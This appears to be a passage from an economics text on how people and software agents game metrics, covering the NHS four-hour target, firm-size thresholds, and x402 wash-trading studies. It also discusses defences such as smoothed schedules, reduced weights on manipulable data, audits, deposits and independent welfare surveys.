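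Hospitals could have produced the spike by writing down false times. Gruber and colleagues tested for this by checking the last digits of the recorded times, which should be evenly spread if staff record them honestly. They estimated that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. Also, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, and a hospital willing to falsify its records would presumably have falsified a few more to avoid the fines.

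Doctors did game the target by admitting more patients to wards, which stops the clock. The target raised the probability of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. The study found no significant increase in days spent in hospital or procedures performed, so many of these admissions seem to have been placeholders. They still raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about $126 per patient.

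The study calculated what the admission rate just before four hours would have been if hospitals had hurried the same patients through but doctors had treated everyone as usual. The difference between that rate and the actual one is the target's effect on treatment. Comparing patients on either side of four hours would not have isolated this effect, because the patients whom hospitals hurried through would have been likelier to need admission anyway.

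The same calculation for deaths shows that the target saved lives. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by about 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year, the reduction was 3%. Counting only that year, the cost was about $43,000 per year of life saved. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the three researchers held posts, calculated in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* that the target prevented around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13. This figure scales up the same estimate, so it isn't separate confirmation.

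The shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, seem to have saved these lives. Patients with more serious diagnoses had larger reductions in waiting time and deaths, although their admissions rose no more than other patients' did. When wards were crowded, the target caused fewer extra admissions, but its effect on deaths hardly changed. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, also cites Canadian research linking longer waits to more deaths.

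These results assume that the hurried patients were similar to those who still waited more than four hours. The two groups were about the same age and equally likely to have arrived by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse previous health, which would make the estimated benefit too small if it mattered. The study also holds staffing and computer systems constant, so it doesn't measure everything the policy changed.

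The target worked despite the gaming because the easiest ways to meet it included treating people sooner. A designer needed the death records to see that it was working, and hospitals couldn't improve those by admitting somebody at 3 hours and 55 minutes. If she had found only the spike and the placeholder admissions, she might have abolished the target.

### French firms with 49 employees

Many additional labour laws apply to French firms once they reach 50 employees, and an unusual number of firms stop just short of that size. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what this costs.

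They started from a model by the economist Robert Lucas in which better managers run larger firms. The model predicts how many firms of each size there would be without the threshold, and the researchers estimated the cost of the laws by finding the value that best explained how actual firm sizes differ from this prediction. The estimated cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The total loss was 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fully adjust, or 1.3% if they could fall freely. Workers lost most, while small firms gained because their larger competitors had higher costs.

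These figures depend much more on a model than the hospital results do, and the laws' benefits for workers must be considered separately. But the losses have a plausible source. If a manager who could run a firm of 60 stops at 49, the other 11 people have to find work elsewhere, perhaps under a less capable manager. The owner might instead set up two companies of 30 employees each, if the law lets her count them separately. The data on firm size would then be misleading in much the same way as the $60 principal's three accounts.

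### Agents at a threshold

These studies are about people, and their results don't necessarily apply to AI agents. Agents might find thresholds faster, respond to them together and open accounts easily, but the evidence for these three claims differs.

The simulated workers in the AI Economist learned to move income between years to avoid tax, which is some evidence that software can find a profitable gap in a schedule without instructions. But they had a great deal of practice, so this doesn't show that an agent would quickly spot a new threshold in a real market.

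How much people bunch at a threshold depends heavily on how well they know the rules. In *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts of the EITC on Earnings*, Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012) found that sharp bunching among the self-employed under the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) varied between areas, and used it as a measure of how well people there knew the rules. An agent could read the rules for its principal wherever she lived. If every seller in the fee example had such an agent, the number who moved below $1,000 could rise from 120 to about 217 without any change in the fee.

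The evidence that agents would respond together is more indirect. Claude and GPT-4.1 both favoured products in the top row of the mock shop, so agents can make the same choice without communicating. Many copies of one model would probably also respond alike to a threshold, but the shop experiment didn't test that. Agents that cooperate could do more. For example, a platform that represents both the poorest principal and the third could arrange the $1 transfer in the table and report the lower share as progress.

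How easily an agent can open extra accounts depends on the market's admission rules. It is easy if the market asks only for a registration form, which software can fill in, and harder if it asks for a different passport each time. The five-person example proves that splitting would distort the indicators, but it doesn't show that agents do it. Counts of digital wallets in payment data raise the same problem.

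Splitting would also defeat the usual method of estimating bunching, which assumes that people far from the threshold don't respond to it. A seller with monthly sales of $5,000 could divide them among five accounts of $1,000. The designer would see five more accounts just below the threshold and none missing just above it. If she kept widening the range she searched above it to find the missing sellers, she would include many who had done nothing unusual.

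### Replacing a single line

The designer can replace a notch with a smooth schedule. If the market pays $8 a week to everyone who gains less than $20, a person who gains $19 ends up with $27, while one who gains $21 ends up with only $21. If it instead pays half of each person's shortfall from $20, the three poorest, who gain $4, $9 and $19, receive $8, $5.50 and 50 cents. Nobody ends up with less by gaining more, so there is no dominated range.

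The incentive is weaker but affects more people. Everyone below $20 now loses 50 cents of support with each additional dollar, and can collect 50 cents by hiding a dollar. Splitting is also still profitable, since the $60 principal could open twelve accounts of $5 and collect $90. A smooth schedule also produces less of a spike, so the designer is less likely to notice that something is wrong.

Once a patient has stayed for five hours, the hospital has already missed the four-hour target and can't avoid the $300 charge by hurrying. A smooth schedule might fix this. If the hospital were charged $1 for every minute past four hours, it would still have a reason to treat her before six hours had passed.

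Severity-weighted measures, such as the squared index, address a different problem by giving designers who are judged by them little reason to ignore the poorest. Giving $1 to the poorest of the five principals lowers the squared index 31 times as much as giving it to the person at $19. But the index is also more sensitive to false or mistaken reports about people at the bottom. If the person at $4 reports zero, the index rises from 0.189 to 0.261, while the share below the floor stays at 60%. The index therefore suits a market that can check the lowest gains, but it doesn't protect against splitting.

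Several floors are easier to explain to the public than squares. With floors at $5, $10 and $20, the shares below them are 20%, 40% and 60%. If the designer weights the floors equally, each one matters less, but there are now three places to bunch. Three floors can also miss the same losses as one. After the $1 transfer from the poorest, the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. This still looks like an improvement, because the poorest person was already below the lowest floor and their loss doesn't change any of the shares.

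Adding more floors helps. With a floor at every whole dollar up to $20, the average of the twenty shares equals the average shortfall, 0.28, both before and after the transfer. To make the transfer count as harmful, the designer would have to give the lower floors more weight, which again produces something like the squared index.

She could also check each floor separately instead of combining them. *A Unified Approach* describes a test under which one distribution has less poverty than another only if the share of accounts below the floor is lower at some floor and higher at none. The transfer fails this test because it raises the share below $4 from zero to 20%. Splitting the $60 account passes if she checks floors only up to $20. But at a floor of $21, the three new accounts also count as poor, and the share rises from 60% to 86%.

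## Fake transactions and inflated volume

Someone who splits one account into three makes a market look as if it has more users. If those accounts then trade with one another, they also raise the market's volume, whether that means the number of trades or the money that changes hands, although nobody has gained anything.

Designers and investors have good reasons to like volume as a measure. Payment records already contain it, anyone can compare it between markets, and an operator that charges a percentage earns more when it rises. It is also somewhat related to welfare, because people normally trade only if both sides expect to gain. A market with 1,000 voluntary trades a day probably creates more surplus than one with ten.

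A trade that benefits nobody adds as much to volume as a trade at the same price that benefits both sides. Suppose the owner of the folding bike, who values it at $30, sells it for $65 to the buyer who values it at $80. The trade adds $65 to volume and creates $50 of surplus. If he instead sells the bike to his own second account for $65 and buys it back at the same price five times, the market records ten trades and $650 of volume. The surplus is zero, or slightly less after the cost of processing the payments.

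### When a fake trade pays

The bike's owner is wash trading, which means trading between accounts that the same party controls to make it look like there is activity. Incentive farming is broader and covers anything people do only to collect a reward tied to a metric. A farmer might, for example, pay a stranger $1 for a worthless file because the market gives every buyer a token that she can resell for $1.20.

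A wash trade pays if the reward per transaction is larger than the fee plus the cost of capital:

r > f + iKt,

where r is the reward, f is the fee, K is the money tied up, t is how long it is tied up in years, and i is the annual interest rate. Suppose a seller buys his own $90 suitcase with a card. A 3% card fee costs him $2.70, and if the money takes three days to come back to him, interest at 5% a year adds about 4 cents. A bonus of $2 per completed order wouldn't tempt him, but a bonus of $3 would.

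A non-cash reward, such as a higher place in a ranking, can also motivate fake transactions. If that place is worth $5,000 to a seller and he needs ten million transactions to reach it, each one earns him $0.0005. That is far less than a card fee, so faking them is worthwhile only where transactions cost almost nothing, which means a very low c in the earlier gaming model.

### Who pays in an x402 purchase

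Software agents already have a payment system with that property, called x402. It is a protocol, or shared set of rules, that lets a program pay for something as part of an ordinary web request. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed it with Cloudflare and launched it in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's engineers reserved in 1997 for a payment system that was never introduced, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

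Suppose an agent wants data from a service that charges one cent per request. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* describes the exchange in roughly these steps:

1. The agent asks the service's server for the data.
2. The server replies with the code 402, the price and where to send the money.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer one cent from its digital wallet and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
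4. A facilitator, a company that handles payments for the seller, checks the authorisation and submits the transfer to a blockchain, which is a public ledger shared by many computers.
5. The server sends the data and confirms the payment.

The payment is usually in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. Every blockchain transaction incurs a processing charge called gas, but the facilitator pays it, so the agent spends only one cent. This makes very small purchases practical, since a fixed card fee would cost far more than the data. Having the facilitator pay for gas also removes the largest cost of a wash trade.

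The x402 protocol doesn't require the buyer to be an AI agent, as Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs. An ordinary script can follow the same steps and leave the same record. Yet people often treat these records as a measure of agents' demand. When the transaction count on Base, the blockchain with the most x402 activity, passed 100 million, crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* called it one of the clearest signs yet that payments between machines were gaining traction. The data company behind Dune's *Agentic payments* labels these payments as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence.

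### Following the money

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026 to find out how much of the count reflects independent buyers. They found 136,708,672 settlements, or completed payments, worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each.

The ledger identifies wallets but not their owners, and it doesn't record whether a seller delivered anything. Ling and colleagues therefore check where the money ends up, a test they call value closure. A facilitator only passes a buyer's payment on to the seller. If the seller's wallet then sends the money it received back to the account that funded its customers, the money has gone in a circle without paying anyone outside it.

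To apply the test, they start with the wallets that receive the most payments and trace where each payer's money came from. If a recipient's payers all got their money from one source that funds almost nobody else, the source, the payers and the recipient form a cluster. Wallets with nearly identical, improbable address patterns can also form one. Two wallets don't join a cluster just because both drew money from the same large exchange, since an exchange serves many unrelated customers.

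Each payment then falls into one of three tiers:

- Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or pays another wallet in a cluster that no money ever leaves.
- Internal: the payer and recipient belong to the same cluster, but some money does leave it.
- Unattributed: the payment goes to someone outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster.

| Tier | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
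|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments by paying themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of one another. The fictitious tier probably accounts for so much of the value because a wallet can pay itself any amount without losing money.

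The number of buyers also fell as the number of payments rose. In October 2025, 175,234 wallets made an average of 23 payments each. In December, only 46,791 wallets made payments, but they averaged 920 each. A designer who tracked only total payments would have seen rapid growth and missed the drop in buyers.

The internal tier is harder to interpret. A company that holds its customers' money might fund all their agents from one account and use the blockchain to record each agent's spending. Those payments could reflect real purchases. Ling and colleagues compare them to entries in a payment processor's internal accounts, which nobody would count as merchant sales. They make no claim about intent and don't say that the clusters' operators lack genuine business. About 85% of the payments took place within linked groups of wallets, but the study proves only 21% to be fake.

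The three largest internal clusters each have supporting evidence besides shared funding, such as takings that return to the funder or wallets that first became active on the same day. If every cluster without such evidence were actually made up of independent people, the share within linked groups would fall from 85% to 72%.

### What the bounds leave open

Ling and colleagues put independent activity between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower bound is the value of unattributed payments to services listed in Coinbase's public directory. The upper bound includes everything they could not prove fictitious.

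Most of the gap is payments to wallets that nobody can identify, which might belong to private services or to ordinary people moving money around. The lower bound is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers found no link between these payers and the listed services, but they accept that the two could still be related.

The unattributed tier could also contain careful wash trading. The three self-paying wallets got their first money from exchanges, where the researchers stop tracing. They are in the fictitious tier only because each paid itself. If their owner had made them pay one another, the researchers might have found no connection between them.

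Incentive farming can pass the value-closure test too, because a farmer's money may go to somebody else. The surge in October 2025 began with the launch of PING, a token that people could create by paying through x402. Many of the buyers were probably independent of the seller, and some may have made money by reselling the token. But their payments are weak evidence of how much anyone wants agents to buy data.

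Counting services would be no better than counting payments. Coinbase's directory had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but these had only 811 recipients among them, 249 of which had earned $10 or more. Two recipients accounted for 77% of the listings and had together earned about $2,234. Coinbase adds an eligible service to the directory after its facilitator settles a payment for it, so even an honest seller has a reason to pay itself once.

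### The cost of 31.6 million payments

The largest internal cluster shows how cheap volume can be. A funder who started with $10,000 supplied 337 wallets, which made 31,551,433 payments to a single recipient. The payments came to $415,765, or about 1.3 cents each. The recipient sent $408,848 back to the funder, so the net cost was

$415,765 − $408,848 = $6,917,

or about $0.0002 per payment.

Interest on $10,000 of capital at 5% for the full 280 days would have added only about $384 to the operator's costs, or roughly a thousandth of a cent per payment. A total reward of more than about $7,300 would have covered those costs. Ling and colleagues can't observe whether the operator received such a reward, but they note that a public site ranks services by completed transactions and that promoters of several tokens point to payment counts.

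The facilitators paid much more than the operator did. Ling and colleagues estimate that gas for all 136.7 million payments cost about $355,583. At the average cost per payment, this cluster's share was roughly $82,000, twelve times the operator's net cost. That estimate uses only 39 receipts. A second estimate, based on 612 receipts, is $142,996, which would make the cluster's share about $33,000. Part of the money was a transfer to whoever runs the blockchain, so less was wasted than was paid. But the facilitators' subsidy, which was meant to help real users get started, went mostly to payments within clusters.

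### The January 2026 fee

Coinbase's facilitator handled nearly two-thirds of the payments in the study. On 1 January 2026, Coinbase began charging $0.001 for each transaction after the first 1,000 each month. If this fee had applied to all of the largest cluster's payments, it would have added about $31,500 to the operator's costs, raising them more than fivefold.

Daily payments fell by about 684,000 on the day the fee began, the largest sustained fall of the period. Payments totaled 43 million in December and about 12 million in January. Jun (2026), in *Where you at, x402?*, reported in mid-January that the share of wash trading and similar activity had also dropped, according to the data firm Artemis. We would expect that share to drop if the fee deterred fake payments more than real ones.

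It is unclear how much of the fall the fee caused. Several fleets of wallets shut down within days of the change, and Ling and colleagues don't try to separate the effect of these shutdowns from that of the fee. The fee may have caused the shutdowns, or the operators may have finished what they were doing. The self-paying wallets had stopped on 28 November, three days before Coinbase announced the fee, so at least one large campaign seems to have ended for another reason. Comparing these results with facilitators that stayed free over the same weeks would give better evidence of the fee's effect.

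A flat fee also falls on honest sellers. A fee of a tenth of a cent takes 10% of a one-cent sale and all of a $0.001 sale. Coinbase now lets sellers collect thousands of payments in one blockchain transaction and pay the fee once. This helps honest sellers but makes transaction counts a less reliable measure of demand. A service with 5,000 real purchases might now add one transaction to the total, while a wash trader who wants a high count can still settle every payment separately.

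### When honest users are bots too

Investigators of wash trading usually look for behaviour that would be strange in a human customer. Ling and colleagues explain why most of these signs help little when the honest customers are programs.

| Usual sign of wash trading | Why it doesn't settle the matter here |
|---|---|
| Activity at all hours and regular intervals | An honest agent may run on a schedule |
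| Many identical or round amounts | Services often charge a fixed price per request |
| Many wallets with one source of money | A company may fund all its customers' agents from one account |
| Prices or orders that look wrong | A simple payment has no order book or market price to check |

A case on Polygon, another blockchain, had nearly all of these signs. According to the crypto research firm Four Pillars, 30 new wallets appeared on 18 January 2026 and made about 1.93 million payments over the following two weeks. Almost every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address. Each wallet made nearly as many payments per day as the others, and all of them cut back sharply on 1 February.

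This looks like an attempt to inflate the count, but the recipient handled payments for agents that collect data from social media, and 30 copies of an agent with a fixed daily task would behave the same way. Four Pillars concluded that the blockchain records can't show which explanation is right. Artemis's wash-trading filter apparently accepted most of these payments, since it classified about 2.2 million Polygon transactions from that period as real, more than the other wallets could have made.

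Timing may still help a little in telling fake payments from honest ones. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each wallet's payments rose and fell over the day, on a scale where 0 means equally active at every hour. The median was 0.79 for wallets that bought from listed services, 0.12 for wallets in internal clusters and 0.08 for wallets that made fictitious payments. The wallets that bought from listed services may be more active when their users are awake. If agents start to do more work unprompted, honest payments could become just as evenly spread over the day.

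Short-lived wallets, which investigators also often suspect, were much rarer in the fictitious and internal groups than among wallets overall. Only about 2% of the wallets in those groups were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all wallets.

Ling and colleagues also trained statistical models to classify the unattributed payers by their behaviour, and 88% were classified as resembling manufactured activity. This is weak evidence because the models were trained on the opinions of seven human reviewers, who had to rely on behaviour that honest agents may share. The researchers leave the result out of their bounds for the same reason.

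### Three totals for one month

Estimates of AI agent payments can differ by a factor of 15 depending on what counts as a real payment. Bloomberg reported that agents made $24 million in payments between 5 February and 7 March 2026, a figure from the payment protocol's own website, x402.org, according to ForkLog's *Bloomberg’s AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold*. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, found about $3 million for the same period in blockchain data from the firm Allium. Artemis's filter then removed wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or passed money in circles, which left $1.6 million.

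Wash trading explains only the drop from $3 million to $1.6 million. The much larger gap, from $24 million to $3 million, is between two totals that are both supposed to measure payments before wash trades are removed. The $24 million total is hard to reconcile with other data. Ling and colleagues counted about 145,500 payments a day on Base in the first half of 2026, so $24 million in a month would require an average of roughly $5.50 per payment if most of the activity was on Base. The average over their whole study was 32 cents. PaymentsJournal's *Agentic commerce traffic on Coinbase’s protocol has yet to accelerate* reports about $28,000 a day for roughly the same month, or $840,000 over 30 days.

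x402.org may not have been updating its figure. Stablecoin Insider's *How to Price an x402 API in USDC (2026)* quotes a figure of $24.24 million from the site for the 30 days to 24 August, almost exactly the figure Bloomberg reported in March.

Totals for longer periods also depend on definitions. Hodge found $52.7 million in payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Ling and colleagues found $44.1 million on Base and, using a looser method, $9.0 million on Solana. These unfiltered totals are similar, although they cover slightly different periods and blockchains. They differ greatly after each source removes the payments it doesn't consider real or agentic.

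| Source | Payments included | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hodge | All x402 payments found on three blockchains | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | All x402 payments found on Base | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Payments left after three screens | $25.6 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Everything not provably fictitious | $20.3 million |
| Visa | Everything except identified wash trades and tests, to April 2026 | $15.0 million |
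| Hodge | Screened payments that could plausibly come from agents | $1.9 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Unattributed payments to listed services | $0.19 million |
| Hodge | Screened payments that pass a strict test for agents | $0.15 million |

Hodge's three screens remove wallets that pay themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. The last screen also removes new sellers who have only nine customers, all of them honest, and all three screens could miss 337 wallets under common control.

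Hodge then estimates that agents made between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened payments by value. The higher figure counts payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The lower figure counts only those who also paid this way for months and either joined a public register of agents or paid more than one seller. He accepts that the tests may miss many agents, because an agent that buys the same data at the same price every day looks like a script. The tests may also count some scripts as agents, since a script could easily vary its payments.

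The two smallest amounts in the table are close, but they measure different things. Ling and colleagues ask whether the buyer and seller are independent, and Hodge asks whether the buyer is an agent. A shop owner who writes a simple script to buy weather data creates real demand without using an agent, while an AI agent that pays another of its operator's wallets creates none. A designer interested in welfare should care more about independence, because the shop owner benefits from the data whatever software pays for it.

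Some estimates may also cover different systems. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) cites a report by the trading firm Keyrock, which put agents' transactions over the past year at $73 million. That is more than Hodge found on x402 over a longer period, so Keyrock presumably included payments outside x402 or used a looser rule for what to count.

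### Exchanges, collectibles and prediction markets

Wash trading was common in crypto markets before AI agents could make payments. In *Crypto Wash Trading* (2023), Lin William Cong, Xi Li, Ke Tang and Yang Yang examined 29 cryptocurrency exchanges and estimated that fake trades averaged over 70% of reported volume on the unregulated ones. One sign they used was trade size. People tend to trade round amounts, so if an exchange has too few round trades, programs are probably generating many of the others. The inflated volume helped exchanges climb public rankings.

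Fake trades also distorted the market for NFTs, digital certificates of ownership for things such as artworks. Dune's *NFT wash trading on Ethereum* attributes much of the wash trading to token rewards and some to collectors trying to move their collections up the rankings. The Defiant's *Wash Trading Accounted For Over Half Of NFT Volume in 2022* reports that unfiltered sales peaked at over $5 billion a week in January 2022, but sales excluding wash trades had peaked at $1.8 billion a week the previous August. The unfiltered figures therefore made the market appear to be growing for months after real trading had started to shrink.

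The apparent scale of fake trading on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events such as elections, depends heavily on whether it is measured in wallets, money or purchases. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) used records of 588 million trades and excluded buyers who did most of their trading with very few other wallets. This filter flagged 17.7% of all wallets, but they accounted for only 3.9% of the money spent and about 0.4% of the purchases.

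The filter scores each wallet by squaring the share of its trading done with each other wallet and adding up the squares. A wallet that splits its trading equally between two others scores 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5, which is just enough to exclude it. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat a high score as a sign of possible wash trading, not proof. Someone who makes a single bet against one other person scores 1, the maximum, so the 17.7% could include many people who tried the site once.

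## Measuring and rewarding when participants will respond

Filters like these screen for fake activity after a market has rewarded it. A designer can also plan for people's responses when she decides what to reward, how strongly, and how to find out whether anyone is better off.

### Weaker rewards

Suppose a market pays shopping agents a bonus for speed. An agent can spend its computing time on finishing sooner or on checking that the product fits the request, but the market can measure only how soon the agent finishes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem using the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Such teachers may neglect creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

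If a worker can move effort freely between two tasks, any bonus for one draws all the effort away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. This may explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. A builder could earn the bonus by neglecting details that the owner can't easily check.

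When the tasks compete less closely, some bonus is worthwhile. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of measured work is B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values of another unit of the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is how much unmeasured work each unit of measured work displaces. If a unit of speed (measured) and a unit of checking (unmeasured) are each worth $1 and k is 0.6, the designer should pay 40 cents for a unit of speed. If a unit of checking is worth $2 instead, the best bonus is minus 20 cents, so she should charge agents for being fast.

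A market designer can also change an agent's job instead of its bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that restrictions can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure, so a designer might bar agents that give advice from taking commissions. They also find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A designer could therefore pay one agent a bonus for prompt delivery and another a flat fee for choosing the product.

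The case for flat pay assumes that people do some work willingly without a bonus. A company that supplies shopping agents may not do extra work willingly, because it pays for the computing time each additional check uses. With a flat fee, it might run the cheapest search that still earns the fee.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

Similar reasoning applies to information. Suppose a market estimates hotels' quality from their ratings, and hotels inflate their ratings more when the market gives ratings more weight. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how much weight to give them.

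In one model, a hotel's rating is q + wg, where q is its quality, g is its ability to game ratings and w is the weight the market puts on the rating. The market's estimate of quality is w times the rating. If q and g are unrelated and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the estimate's average squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴.

| Weight | Why a designer might choose it | Average squared error |
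|---|---|---|
| 0 | She ignores ratings | 1 |
| 1 | It was right before hotels responded | 1 |
| 0.68 | It is right for the ratings it produces | 0.318 |
| 0.59 | It gives the smallest error | 0.289 |

A designer who chooses a weight of 1 does no better than one who ignores ratings. If she keeps re-estimating the weight from new data, she ends up at 0.68, where the new estimate equals the weight she is already using. She can still do better by choosing a lower weight.

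A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the ratings she gets, so lowering it by 0.01 adds only about 0.0004 to the error. The lower weight also gives hotels less reason to inflate the ratings, and the more honest ratings reduce the error by about 0.006. Each further cut helps less, until the two effects balance at 0.59.

A weight of 0.59 is hard to maintain because it makes the ratings so reliable that the best weight for them becomes 0.74. Staff who study the data will want to raise the weight, and hotels that expect this will go back to inflating their ratings. Maintaining it is even harder for a platform with rivals, because a rival can make full use of the better ratings. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that the government may need to step in. Their result can reverse if the designer cares enough about g itself, as a college might if students who prepare well for a test also do well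 in their courses.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, propose fitting a rule to the behaviour it will cause. The designer starts with data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate it. For each possible set of weights, she calculates how much people would manipulate the data, adds that manipulation to it, and measures the rule's error. She then chooses the weights with the smallest error.

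Suppose adding *a* points to its rating costs a hotel *a*²/8, and each rating point raises its score by 0.5. Every hotel then adds 2 points, raising its score by 1 at a cost of 0.5. The designer can correct the scores by subtracting 1 from each, but the hotels keep spending 0.5 because any hotel that stopped would fall a point behind. The designer also needs to know the costs to make this correction. If some hotels can cheat more easily than others, subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't restore the lost information.

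The best evidence on how hard it is for people to change their measured behavior comes from an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). An app recorded how participants used their phones, and the researchers paid them to change particular habits, such as how many calls they made. Participants could alter outgoing messages more easily than incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls.

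The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. When people learned how the app decided, standard prediction rules lost 23% of their performance on average, while rules designed to account for manipulation lost about 8%. The effort needed to manipulate the app would be quite different for software, which can send a thousand texts as easily as one. A designer would have to estimate that effort again whenever agents improved.

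### A stable rule and a good rule

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of rules that change the data they rely on. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it affects the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces, so retraining wouldn't change it. It is performatively optimal if no other rule has a smaller error when each rule's error is measured after people respond to it. In the ratings example, 0.68 is stable and 0.59 is optimal.

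One of their examples, originally about a biased coin, shows that the optimal rule can also be the more extreme one. Suppose 70% of orders from strong sellers go well, and 30% of orders from weak sellers do. For each percentage point that the market's published prediction is above or below 50%, the actual rate rises or falls 0.2 points from its original level, perhaps because good staff prefer sellers with good scores. If the market predicts 70% for strong sellers, their rate becomes 74%. If it then predicts 74%, the rate becomes 74.8%. If the market keeps updating its prediction to match the latest rate, both settle at 75%.

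The optimal prediction for strong sellers, meaning the most accurate one, is about 83%, although only 77% of their orders would then go well. Its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable rule, because exaggerating makes the two groups more different and so easier to predict. Buyers gain nothing on average, since the weak sellers get worse by as much as the strong ones improve. A designer who wants more orders to go well has to make that the objective.

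Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it settles under certain conditions. One condition is that small changes in the rule cause only small changes in the data. In the ratings example, suppose the variance of hotels' gaming ability were 10 instead of 1. A designer who started with a weight of 1 would move to 0.09, then 0.92, then 0.10, and would end up alternating between about 0.89 and 0.11.

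In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that even a stable rule can be far from optimal, and they identify conditions under which a designer can search for the optimal rule directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, compares the problem to a game in which a leader moves first and others respond, an advantage that a designer gives up by only retraining.

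### Audits and deposits

Audits deter faking if the probability of detection times the penalty is greater than the gain from faking. If a fake transaction earns $0.01 and auditors detect 1% of fakes, the penalty must be more than $1 per detected fake.

Fines don't deter fakers who use disposable accounts. Suppose a new account costs 5 cents and the market closes any account it catches faking. A faker makes about 100 fakes on average before the market catches him, earning $1, and then spends 5 cents on another account. A larger fine makes no difference if the account is empty and nobody knows who owns it.

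A $1 deposit for each account restores the penalty if the market also holds back rewards until it finishes its audits. Otherwise, a cheater could make 1,000 fakes in a minute, collect $10 and abandon the deposit. If the market holds the rewards and cancels all of them when it finds one fake, the cheater can't expect to profit, however many fakes they make.

Deposits are less practical when rewards are large. With a $20 bonus and a 1% chance of detecting a fake, the deposit would have to be about $2,000, which would keep out many small sellers. Detecting 20% of fakes would reduce it to $100, so it is often better to spend money on more audits than to demand larger deposits.

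Auditors also make mistakes, and honest participants then lose their deposits. For example, payment records weren't enough to tell whether the similar wallets on Polygon belonged to a faker. A market that takes deposits therefore needs an appeals process and a fairly high standard of proof, which lowers the detection rate, so deposits must be larger.

### Outcomes that nobody gets paid for

All these defences protect a proxy for welfare. A designer also needs a measure of welfare that participants have little reason or ability to influence. Death records served this purpose for the English hospitals' four-hour target.

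Suppose 10,000 residents of a town use agents to trade second-hand goods, making 4,000 sales a month. Each month, a university picks 100 residents at random and asks what they hope to buy or sell, the most they would pay and the least they would accept. The agents never see the answers. At the end of the month, the university finds out what each resident got, at what price and whether it works, then calculates each resident's gain. Residents whose agents found nothing stay in the sample with a gain of zero.

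Nobody's pay or ranking depends on the results, but the operator still has an interest in them because bad results may lead to new rules. The operator therefore shouldn't choose the sample or know who is in it, so that it can improve the results only by treating everybody better.

The method is slow and costs money. If residents' monthly gains have a standard deviation of $15, and half the residents use a free agent and half a paid one, a year's 1,200 interviews would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $2.50 between the two groups. With one quarter's interviews, the gap would have to be about $5 to be detected as reliably. At $10 per interview, the survey costs $12,000 a year, or 25 cents per sale. Some outcomes take even longer to observe, such as whether a new job suits someone.

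The university should record people's opinions, the prices, and what another agent could have got for the same request. A satisfaction survey alone would be cheaper, but in Project Deal people rated the weaker agent's deals just as fair as the stronger agent's.

Whoever runs the survey must also follow up with people who don't reply. Suppose half of the residents gain $12 and the other half $4, but 60% of the first group answer and only 20% of the second. The average gain among those who answer is $10, although the average for all residents is $8.

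### Several measures and secret measures

Using several measures can make gaming less worthwhile. Suppose one model scores sellers only by ratings and another only by delivery times, each with a weight of 0.5. Averaging the models gives each measure a weight of 0.25. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, what people spend on manipulating a measure rises with the square of its weight, so total spending is half what it would be under either scoring model alone. Averaging two such models can't reduce spending by more than half, and averaging two identical models doesn't reduce it at all.

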